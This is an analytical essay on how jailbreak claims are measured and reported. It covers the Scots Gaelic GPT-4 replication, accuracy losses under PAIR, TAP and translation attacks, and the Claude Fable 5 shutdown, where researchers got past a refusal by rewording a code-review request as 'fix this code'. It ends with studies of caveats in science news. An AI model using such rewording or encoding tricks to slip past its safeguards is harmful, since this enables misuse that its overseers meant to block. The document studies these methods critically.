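What counted as a success also affects how much the failed replication of the Scots Gaelic example proves. In *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024), who were members of the StrongREJECT team, recall that the 43% claim excited them when they began studying jailbreaks. The paper by Souly and colleagues gives the details of the test.

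The team sent the translated request about a homemade explosive to the same version of GPT-4 three times, with the temperature at zero. All three answers opened much like the published excerpt. The rest of each answer listed planning the project, gathering materials, building the device and testing it, without enough detail to be usable. An older version of GPT-4 gave similar answers.

The team repeated the showcased example but not the test on 520 requests, so the replication neither disproves the 43% nor gives a corrected rate. Yong and colleagues had also defined success differently. Their human annotators counted an answer as a success if it engaged with the request and stayed on topic, and put complete nonsense in a separate category. A vague answer about explosives meets that definition. Yong and colleagues did overstate their result by changing "engages" to "actionable items" in the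 abstract and by printing an excerpt that stopped before readers could see how empty the answer was. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that the translated answers were less detailed than those from an English jailbreak.

Yong and colleagues released a version of their paper in January 2024, a month before *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* came out, so that version contains no reply to its criticism. It is unclear whether they replied later.

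### How much accuracy jailbroken answers lose

A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. Experts would have to check whether instructions for a weapon work, and they would need to know how well the model could have done without the jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by using mathematics and biosecurity questions with known answers, which they had made models refuse through a system prompt or extra training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they relied on the model's own safety training and reworded sums to be about things like bombs. They calculated what they called the jailbreak tax as

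$$\frac{\text{normal accuracy}-\text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{normal accuracy}},$$

and left out questions that the model still refused, so that refusals wouldn't count as wrong answers.

| Method | Model and task | Share of normal accuracy lost |
|---|---|---:|
| PAIR (a second AI model rewrites the prompt until it works) | Llama 3.1 70B, school mathematics | up to 91% |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 70B, hardest competition mathematics | over 80% |
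| TAP (a version of PAIR that explores several rewrites) | Llama 3.1 70B, hardest competition mathematics | over 40% |
| Translation into another language | Llama 3.1 70B, hardest competition mathematics | over 40% |
| Many examples of compliant answers | Llama 3.1 70B, school mathematics and biosecurity | little |
| Retraining the model to answer | Llama 3.1 70B, school mathematics and biosecurity | little |
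| Most damaging method tried | Claude 3.5 Haiku, reworded school mathematics | 26% |

Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 93.9% of the school questions right, so a 91% loss of accuracy leaves it with about 8%. The success rate would not show this drop. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a method got past refusals and how much it reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP both got an answer more than 99% of the time. The method that uses many examples preserved accuracy well but got past Llama 3.1 70B's biosecurity refusals less than 20% of the time.

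These results also show a limit of StrongREJECT. Souly and colleagues had identified PAIR as one of the few effective jailbreaks. But their judge scores whether an answer is specific and convincing, and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can easily be both.

Findings differ on whether stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found similar losses in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues found that the average loss fell from about a third to under a tenth as Claude models became stronger. A jailbroken Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, beat an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five of their science tests. The loss also varied with the type of question. Averaged over the models, it was 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall and 21.8% on a graduate-level science test that requires more reasoning.

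The two studies may have reached different results partly because they tested different things. Zhu and colleagues applied fixed templates and codes, which keep the question intact, while the worst losses in the earlier study came from a method in which another model rewrites the prompt and may garble it. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. Their finding is a strong reason not to count on jailbreaks ruining a frontier model's answers, but the large loss in their trial on a longer task suggests that some jailbreaks do reduce a model's abilities.

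### When a weak result still matters

A jailbreak with a low success rate or poor answers can still matter, because the flaw may outlast the weakness that makes it harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such findings from their criticism when the tester only wants an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure is possible. One verified success is enough for that, however many tries it took.

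The Scots Gaelic result may matter even if every answer was useless. GPT-4 engaged with 43% of the requests in Scots Gaelic and fewer than 1% in English. It had learned to understand Scots Gaelic but not to refuse harmful requests in it reliably. The answers may have been vague partly because GPT-4 wrote Scots Gaelic poorly. If so, a later model with the same gap but better Gaelic could give real help.

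Zhu and colleagues found direct evidence that stronger models can make a weak jailbreak useful. Some of their jailbreaks encoded the question, and Opus 4.5 could read several encodings that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Across the three models they examined, decoding success correlated strongly with correct answers ($r=0.79$). Someone who had tested those jailbreaks only on Haiku 4.5 would have reported gibberish and might reasonably have called them harmless.

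Still, "it might work on a stronger model" is a prediction anyone can make about any failed jailbreak. Safeguards change between models as well as abilities. The character strings that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on the more capable GPT-4o, and a model that can read a coded prompt perfectly may be protected by a classifier that can read it too. A weak result is a good reason to repeat the test on each new model with its safeguards on, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak will work there.

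## What happened when a report on Claude Fable 5 reached the US government?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of the model's safeguards. By mid-June only one outside expert had said publicly that she had read the report. Everyone else based their arguments on retellings, which left out different things.

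### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly every human expert, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

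Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first Glasswing partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune magazine, reported that Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week, found the bypass and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

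Other accounts of Jassy's role differ. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, a Politico story by Cai and Haslett (2026), cited a person who said that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, included two more accounts. The Financial Times reported that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday and raised broad concerns about frontier models. A WIRED reporter's source said that Jassy first tried to phone Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called Bessent when Amodei didn't answer. An Amazon spokesperson did not resolve these differences, saying that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company doesn't share the details.

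At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not say what any of them had found.

On Friday 12 June, senior officials met to discuss the model and then contacted Anthropic. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Amodei took part in three calls that day. He argued that the bypass was specific and did not carry the risk of a universal jailbreak. He also asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to Cai and Haslett.

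At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls, which normally stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Under US rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Amodei told Lutnick the order meant the model could not stay available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi.

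### The government's case

Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation he cited applies to users from specified countries, including Russia and China, while the order applied to foreigners from every country. He also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The accounts linking the order to the Amazon report therefore come from Anthropic, unnamed officials and David Sacks.

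Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, set out the administration's case in a post on X on 13 June. He said he believed his account to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so it was second-hand too. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his claim that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he declined. Sacks argued that because Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, it could hardly call a bypass that let people operate one "not serious". He said that the administration had acted reluctantly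 and wanted Fable back on the market once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

Officials made similar points to Cai and Haslett. They had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". They had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his company's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and were baffled that he would not take the system down over a known weakness. One senior official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

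The government's argument is that if Fable is a dangerous model held back by safeguards, a gap in those safeguards matters even if the Amazon researchers who got through it produced nothing dangerous. thezvi, who rejects this argument, puts it fairly with an analogy: if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the worry is that it got out.

Jailbreaks of Fable were known before Amazon found one. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in the model card, which describes a model and its test results, that the UK's AISI had developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. Anthropic had also said at the launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. If any jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw a model, officials could have objected before 9 June. To justify acting on 12 June, they needed evidence that Amazon's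 method gave access to more of Mythos than earlier ones did, or that many more people could use it.

### What the report showed

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities, read the report because Anthropic sent it to her privately and asked for her opinion. She disclosed this at the start of Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* but did not mention whether Anthropic paid her. By her account, the researchers did three things:

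1. They took open-source code with publicly known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused.
2. They asked the models to "fix this code" instead, and Fable 5 complied.
3. Through "a multistep and manual process", they turned the output into scripts that test whether the patches work.

Moussouris concluded that this was "not a guardrail bypass". Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and in her view the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. That is a good argument about harm, but it doesn't quite settle whether the researchers jailbroke the model. Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when they reworded it. If its safeguards should have blocked that work, this was a jailbreak, even if the work was harmless.

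Anthropic's explanation supports that reading. The company had deliberately set its classifiers to block many probably innocent requests as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. It called the Amazon finding a borderline case and put it in the mildest of three groups, below narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones. But the same post listed finding vulnerabilities as an ambiguous activity that could serve attack or defence, so Anthropic's description of the work as "routine defensive cybersecurity" leaves out its possible use in attacks.

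An attacker could use the method too. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could learn from the patch where the flaw was. The attacker would still need to turn that knowledge into a working attack. thezvi argues that someone who has to do that unaided gains nothing meaningful over using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which would fix the same code.

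The experiment is also hard to generalise from. The researchers chose code that they knew contained flaws, whereas an attacker looking at a new program doesn't know whether it has any. Information about the publicly known flaws may also have been in the model's training data. The planted flaws are better evidence because they could not have been in that data, but they can be easy to spot. Moussouris did not say how many planted flaws there were, how difficult they were, how often Fable succeeded or how much skill the manual steps took.

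On Sunday 14 June, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls. About 100 people had signed by the next day, according to Kahn. SC Media, a security news site, reported that they called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and wrote that the jailbreak had enabled only secure code review.

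The signatures are good evidence of what professionals thought of the models, but they add almost no evidence about the report, because Moussouris, who also signed, noted that her colleagues had not read it. In flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, a critic objected that she and three other signatories had also signed a paper in April that described AI-driven attack as "the new baseline". The two positions are compatible, since AI can make attacks much easier in general without having done so in this particular test. But readers who saw the calm letter first would not have guessed that some of its signatories had warned about such attacks two months earlier.

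### What each retelling left out

Moussouris wrote that "fix this code", plus several manual steps, should never have led to an export control. Within days, other accounts began to leave out or change the manual steps. Kahn's headline in Fortune referred to "the three little words" behind the government's decision, and his opening sentence described a technique that "involves just three simple words". He mentioned the manual process several paragraphs later. Techzine, a technology news site, kept "a few follow-up steps" but wrote that the model generated the test scripts, whereas Moussouris had described people turning the output into scripts. thezvi quoted her passage in full but concluded that "there was only the line 'fix this code'".

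| Account | How it described the finding | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, as the press reported him | A jailbreak of the barrier between Fable and Mythos, found by a trusted partner | What the model did, and whether other models could do the same |
| Anthropic on 12 June | A "narrow, non-universal" jailbreak that consisted of asking the model to read code and fix it | The planted flaws, the manual steps and the exploit code |
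| Moussouris | "Fix this code", then manual work to make test scripts | Numbers of any kind, and any mention of exploit code |
| Kahn's headline and opening | Three words | The manual steps, which come later in the article |
| Techzine | A simple command, after which the model wrote test scripts | That people turned the output into scripts |
| thezvi's summary | One line and "fake code" | The manual steps, and the real open-source code |
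| CNAS | A jailbreak that apparently yielded information useful for cyberattacks | The request to fix code, the manual steps and the comparison with other models |

Someone who read only Sacks could conclude that the public had gained the full powers of Mythos, while someone who read only Anthropic's first statement could conclude that nothing had happened beyond a little code repair. The "three words" version alarmed readers who thought that anyone could now get attack code by typing a short phrase, and seemed ridiculous to readers who thought the government had banned a model for fixing bugs. Both groups would have had to reconsider if they had learned that experts prepared the code beforehand and worked on the output afterwards.

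CNAS also wrote that researchers at "Amazon and several other companies" had jailbroken Fable. Axios and Politico had reported only that other companies raised concerns with officials, and Anthropic believed the government had received one potential jailbreak. CNAS may have had another source, but a phone call expressing concern can easily be misreported as a second jailbreak.

CNAS's summary made a similar change to the phrase "verbal evidence," presenting such evidence as the only support for the claim of a jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic had written that the government gave *the company* only verbal evidence. In the same paragraph, Anthropic said it had reviewed a written report that it believed to be the basis for the order. A reader of CNAS's version would probably think that no document existed.

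### What Anthropic added on 30 June

In its first statement, published on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It said other public models could also find them without any bypass. It added that the jailbreaks disclosed to it so far had produced either "entirely benign responses" or minor findings that gave an attacker nothing specific to Mythos.

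The 30 June redeployment post describes the same report, which Anthropic had by then spent two weeks reviewing with the government and Amazon. It says that Fable 5 identified "a number of software vulnerabilities" and that in one case "the model produced code demonstrating how the relevant vulnerability could be exploited." The 12 June statement does not mention exploit code.

The omission matters because finding a flaw and showing how to exploit it are different steps towards an attack. A reader of the first statement would have had no reason to think that Fable had done more than find a flaw. But Anthropic also reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the exploit code gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result, though Amazon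 and the government had both seen the evidence and could have contradicted Anthropic's account.

On 12 June, Anthropic did not mention the exploit code, the detail most favourable to the government. It had the report, or at least a report it took to be the right one, but it may not have finished reading and testing it a few hours after receiving the order. It may also have judged the demonstration too trivial to mention. Public information does not show whether either explanation is correct or whether the omission was deliberate.

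The test scripts Moussouris saw and the exploit code Anthropic described might even be the same thing. A script can check a patch by trying to trigger the flaw, and the same script demonstrates the flaw when run on unpatched software. This would explain why Moussouris saw a defensive tool and Anthropic later described a demonstration of an exploit. They would still disagree about who did the work, since Moussouris emphasised the manual process and Anthropic said that the model produced the code.

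### The new safeguard and the return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, after determining that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Reddie (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Export officials use "diversion" to mean goods reaching people who aren't supposed to have them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

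Claude Fable 5 came back with an additional classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, while CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gave the figure as 99.9%. Fewer than one in a hundred attempts would get through by Anthropic's figure, compared with one in a thousand by CyberScoop's. Neither figure measures how well the classifier handles other ways of asking for the same work.

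Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The first prediction looks too strong if Anthropic's figure is right. The second held up, as Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The fix, a new classifier, also did little to keep attackers from getting the help the Amazon researchers got. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus 4.8, which the company says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The classifier still makes sense as a precaution, in case the technique could get something more harmful from Fable 5.

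Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable jailbreaks and began drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon and other companies. It also said that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This was Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it is somewhat at odds with what a Commerce official told Congress two weeks later. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, said the June order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. If CAISI's experts did think highly of the old safeguards, either they formed that view after 12 June or officials had other reasons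 to act.

### How far does missing context explain the decision?

The simplest explanation is that a harmless finding reached the White House without its context. thezvi compared it to a game of telephone between two people without technical backgrounds, Jassy and Bessent. In thezvi's account, officials had asked Amazon whether anyone could get cyberattack information out of Fable, and Amazon said yes without explaining that this meant little. thezvi based part of this account on an anonymous source and presented the rest as a presumption.

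Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Officials spoke of "proof", a word that suits the claim that Fable could be jailbroken much better than the claim that the jailbreak was dangerous. Sacks described the finding as a way to access Mythos's full abilities, but nothing in Moussouris's or Anthropic's account supports that.

Two points count against missing context as a full explanation for the government's decision. If officials did have the NSA check Amazon's findings, then a highly technical agency had seen more than a summary of a phone call. Officials also heard the missing context before Lutnick's letter went out. In Friday's calls, Anthropic told them that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that it revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems and that other models could do the same. They were not persuaded, and they had reasons to discount the argument, since it came from the company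 with the most to lose and after the government had issued its ultimatum.

The dispute over taking the model down was a more direct cause. Both sides agree that the government told Anthropic to withdraw Fable and that Anthropic did not do so before the letter arrived, but they disagree about nearly everything else. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a person familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's opening position was that this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic said the company never refused to resolve the problem. In Cai and Haslett, officials described hours of pleading, while a person close to Anthropic described a 90-minute deadline and no request to work together.

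The two accounts of Friday's timing conflict less than they seem to. A deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, and the letter arrived almost three hours later, so there was time for an ultimatum followed by a long argument. Sacks's claim that Anthropic declined to "fix" the jailbreak is harder to reconcile with a 90-minute deadline. The company later needed about two weeks to review the evidence, train a classifier and have the government test it, so the only demand it could have met on Friday afternoon was to switch the model off. Even thezvi, who thought the government's case was nonsense, argued that Anthropic should have done that first and objected afterwards.

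Some officials had wanted export controls before anyone at Amazon tested Fable. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before the release. Anthropic had given Mythos access to about 50 organisations that were not on a government-approved list, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House had threatened export controls over that case, and Anthropic says it cut off the company's access when asked. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person who said that suspicions of Chinese-linked access to Mythos were part of the reason for the June order. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in the discussions about the jailbreak.

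The form of the order seems to support this explanation. An American can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can, so a ban on foreign users is an odd response to one. The order also covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. But if Lutnick did tell Amodei that the point was to take the model offline, officials may have chosen export controls because they were a quick legal way to do it. In that case, the form of the order is weak evidence of their motive.

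Relations between Anthropic and the administration were also bad. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks had accused it of fearmongering to win favourable regulation. He and a White House official denied any connection with the June order. Hostility could explain why officials heard Anthropic's technical objections as arrogance, but it doesn't by itself explain why the order came that week. One official told Axios that some people in the administration had argued for giving the company another chance, and that "they screwed us". The government's caution also seems to have extended beyond Anthropic, since DW reported that it asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

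Moussouris's supposed role in causing the export controls seems to have grown in the retelling. Axios wrote that *after* the shutdown Anthropic added "fuel to the fire" by enlisting Moussouris, whom officials saw as a "radical Democrat". In Kahn's summary, her involvement might have "precipitated the export controls". Moussouris's post suggests that she may have had the report before the order, but Axios presented the officials' anger about her as part of the aftermath.

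The evidence suggests that incomplete framing made it easier to treat a narrow finding as proof of a large danger, but it was probably not enough to produce the order by itself. The Amazon report gave officials who already distrusted Anthropic's handling of Mythos something definite to act on, and Anthropic's decision to keep Fable running turned a disagreement about severity into one about compliance. Anthropic had also contributed to the framing by spending two months publicly warning how dangerous Mythos was, and a Friday afternoon call did not easily reassure officials who had believed those warnings.

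### What outsiders can't check without the report

The most important unanswered question is whether the technique could have got more out of Fable than it did. Anthropic showed that weaker models could match the results in the report, so the tasks were too easy to distinguish Fable from a much smaller model such as Haiku 4.5, or to show how much of Mythos's ability the technique could unlock. thezvi proposed a better test, which would use real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not find. Someone using Fable and the Amazon technique would then try to find the flaw without knowing where to look. Success would support the government's fears, while repeated failure would support Anthropic. The Amazon researchers may have tried something similar, since Moussouris says that they tested Mythos too, but she did not describe how the models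 compared.

The report would also show how many times the researchers tried, how long the manual steps took and whether Fable or a person wrote the exploit demonstration. It would not show what Jassy told Bessent, what the other companies reported or what the NSA concluded, any of which may have influenced the decision more than the report did.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the Amazon researchers left anything out. They may have described every manual step and noted that older models could do the same. If so, their write-up was sound, and the context was lost somewhere between them and the people who acted on it.

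## Do caveats and corrections reach the people who saw the claim?

An author can state every condition a jailbreak depended on and still mislead people, because most of them will read only someone else's summary. Within days of the Fable 5 shutdown, several accounts had dropped the manual steps that Moussouris described. The best evidence on how often summaries lose such details comes from health and science news, where researchers can compare a journal article with its press release and the news stories that followed.

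### What journalists keep and what they drop

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 about health-related studies. They compared each release with the journal article behind it and with any national news coverage, 668 stories in all. They counted a release or story as exaggerated only if it went further than the journal article, so they did not count exaggerations in the articles themselves.

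| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release didn't |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusion about humans from research on animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in these stories was already in the universities' press releases, although people often blame journalists for it. The study was observational, so part of the association between exaggeration in the releases and in the news may have another cause, such as an exciting finding that tempted a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. Exaggeration also did not clearly bring the universities more coverage. At least one news story followed 57% of the releases with an exaggerated causal claim, compared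 with 50% of the others, and a gap of that size could easily be chance.

The second row of the table is the closest to a typical jailbreak claim. Like a scientist who has only found a correlation, an author who credits a technique without trying the plain request hasn't shown that the technique caused the result.

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found a suitable caveat in only 62 of 428 press releases (14%) and 107 of 607 news stories (18%).

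*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial that tested whether journalists pass on more caveats when press officers write more of them. Nine UK press offices sent the researchers drafts of 312 releases, and each draft was randomly assigned to one of four groups. For one group, the researchers suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" when a study had found only a correlation. For another, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and the control group got a trivial change of wording. The press offices could refuse the suggestions. Two coders who didn't know which group each release belonged to then read the 2,257 resulting news items.

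When the published release contained a caveat about cause and effect, 80% of the news items left it out. When the release had no such caveat, journalists added one in under 1% of news items.

These percentages sort the releases by what they finally said and ignore the random groups, so they show only a correlation. The randomised comparison gave 15% of news items with such a sentence in the groups that got the suggestion and 10% in the others, which could be chance. The trial had little power to detect a difference because the groups had become too similar. Press offices had started adding caveats on their own, and they turned down about four in ten of the suggested ones. As a result, 40% of releases had the sentence in the groups where the researchers suggested it, and 17% had it in the others. If including it really raises the chance of a caveat in the news from zero to 20%, the expected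 difference between the groups is only

$$0.20\times(0.40-0.17)\approx 0.05,$$

or 5 points, which is what Adams and colleagues observed. (This is a rough check, since the news in both groups contained more caveats than the same reasoning predicts.)

Cautious wording was more likely to carry over into the news when it was part of the claim. For observational studies, 56% of news headlines were cautious when the press release's headline was, compared with 23% when it wasn't. The randomised comparison also found a small effect on headlines: 56% matched the evidence in the groups that got suggested wording, compared with 52% in the others. So a condition such as "with its classifiers switched off" probably has a better chance of reaching readers if it is in the headline of a jailbreak write-up than if it is in a limitations section.

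### Whether caveats drive readers away

Writers may leave caveats out because they expect readers to find them dull or confusing. But Adams and colleagues found no sign that press releases with caveats got less news coverage, though an earlier Dutch study had found a small negative association.

In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested how caveats affect readers. In their first experiment, 164 people read nine short news stories. Some stories had no caveat, some ended with a general call for more research, and some also gave a specific reason for caution. Readers rated either how confident the researchers seemed or how interesting the story was, on a scale from 0 to 100. General caveats lowered the confidence rating by about 14 points and specific ones by about 19. Both changed the interest rating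 by less than half a point. A separate group of 99 people found the stories equally easy to understand with or without caveats.

The team then tried nonsense caveats, which opened with a phrase such as "One caveat to the findings" and continued with something irrelevant. These still lowered perceived confidence by about 6 points. Bott and colleagues concluded that writers should include a caveat even if most readers won't follow it. That is sensible if the aim is general caution, but the result also means that readers can become more doubtful without learning anything. Someone who reads that a jailbreak "may not work in all settings" might trust it a little less and still not know that the researcher tested a model without its classifiers.

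In the last experiment, 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom decided which press releases deserved a story. Adding a caveat to a release made no detectable difference to whether they chose it. When the students explained their decisions about releases with caveats, they gave 17 reasons that concerned the caveat or the need for more research, and 306 that concerned something else, such as novelty or audience size. Working editors may judge differently.

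Caveats seem to reduce sharing on social media. For *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used software to score how uncertain roughly 2.2 million tweets about research sounded. Among tweets by the same person, those that were one standard deviation more uncertain got about 4% fewer retweets. People whose tweets were usually one standard deviation more uncertain than other people's got about 10% fewer.

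In an experiment by the same team, 292 people were also less willing to share uncertain messages than certain ones, by 0.22 standard deviations. ChatGPT had written both versions of each message, and the certain ones were overstated. In one pair, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" an effect in the certain version and "suggests" that it "might potentially" exist in the uncertain one. The experiment therefore compared hedged claims with overclaims, and it is hard to say how willing people would have been to share an accurate sentence that was neither.

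Many of the conditions missing from jailbreak claims can be stated without sounding uncertain. For example, "It worked on 4 of 50 requests, on the June version" is specific and has no hedging. Stavrova and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which words such as "might" reduced trust slightly but numerical ranges mostly did not. If sharing follows the same pattern, an author could give the conditions of a test without losing many readers.

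### What may not carry over to jailbreak news

The press-release studies needed a peer-reviewed article to compare the news with, and a jailbreak often has none. A security company may write the report, the announcement and the advertisement for its own product, so a comparison of the three might find no exaggeration even if all of them overstated the result. When the evidence is secret, as it was for most people who discussed the Amazon report on Fable 5, readers can't make the comparison.

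The finding that caveats don't reduce interest may also fail to hold when a caveat removes what made a jailbreak story newsworthy. Most of the caveats that Bott and colleagues wrote asked for more research or mentioned another possible explanation, which left the original story intact. But if "Researchers break Claude" becomes "Researchers break Claude with its main safeguards turned off", many editors would no longer consider it news.

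Some claims are passed on in conversation, as when Andy Jassy told officials about Amazon's finding. Listeners can't repeat limitations they weren't told about. Health researchers studied written releases and news, so their figures are weak evidence about calls like these.

Health journalists rarely add a caveat that their source left out, and the same is probably true of journalists who cover jailbreaks. A health reporter needs only basic training to know that a correlation doesn't prove a cause. But a reporter has to know about system prompts, classifiers and repeated tries to notice what is missing from a jailbreak write-up, so there is little reason to expect security reporters to do better.

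### Whether people believe a correction when they see one

Psychologists have run many experiments in which people read something false and then a correction. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 such studies with 6,527 participants. On average, the correction did not completely remove the effect of the false information, but the remaining effect was small (a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation).

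Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false information. They worked less well if that source was credible, if people had met the claim several times before the correction, or if time had passed before it appeared. A jailbreak claim can easily meet all the unfavourable conditions. It may come from a respected laboratory and circulate through news sites and social media for months before anyone tests it, and the person who does usually has no connection to the author.

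Another meta-analysis, by Chan and Albarracin (2023), reported that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were "on average, not successful". Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) replied in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this null result came from averaging how far a correction reduced people's false beliefs with how much of the false belief was left afterwards. Chan and Albarracin had entered the second measure with a minus sign.

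Data Colada, a blog about research methods, used a diet as an example to explain the problem. Someone who wants to lose 10 pounds loses 5, falling 5 short of the goal. Nobody would average +5 and −5 and conclude that the diet had no effect.

Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their method in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They wanted to measure whether corrections remove more of misinformation's effect than they leave, with zero meaning that the two amounts are equal. Only 28% of the experiments had measured both amounts, so combining them let the team use more of the data. Corrections alone had an effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). The effect is real but may be smaller than this estimate, because the pattern of published results suggested that researchers had left some failed corrections unpublished.

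The two meta-analyses suggest that corrections help people who read them, but their estimates of how much error remains differ. Walter and Tukachinsky estimate that almost none does, while Chan and Albarracin's figures imply that about half remains in science.

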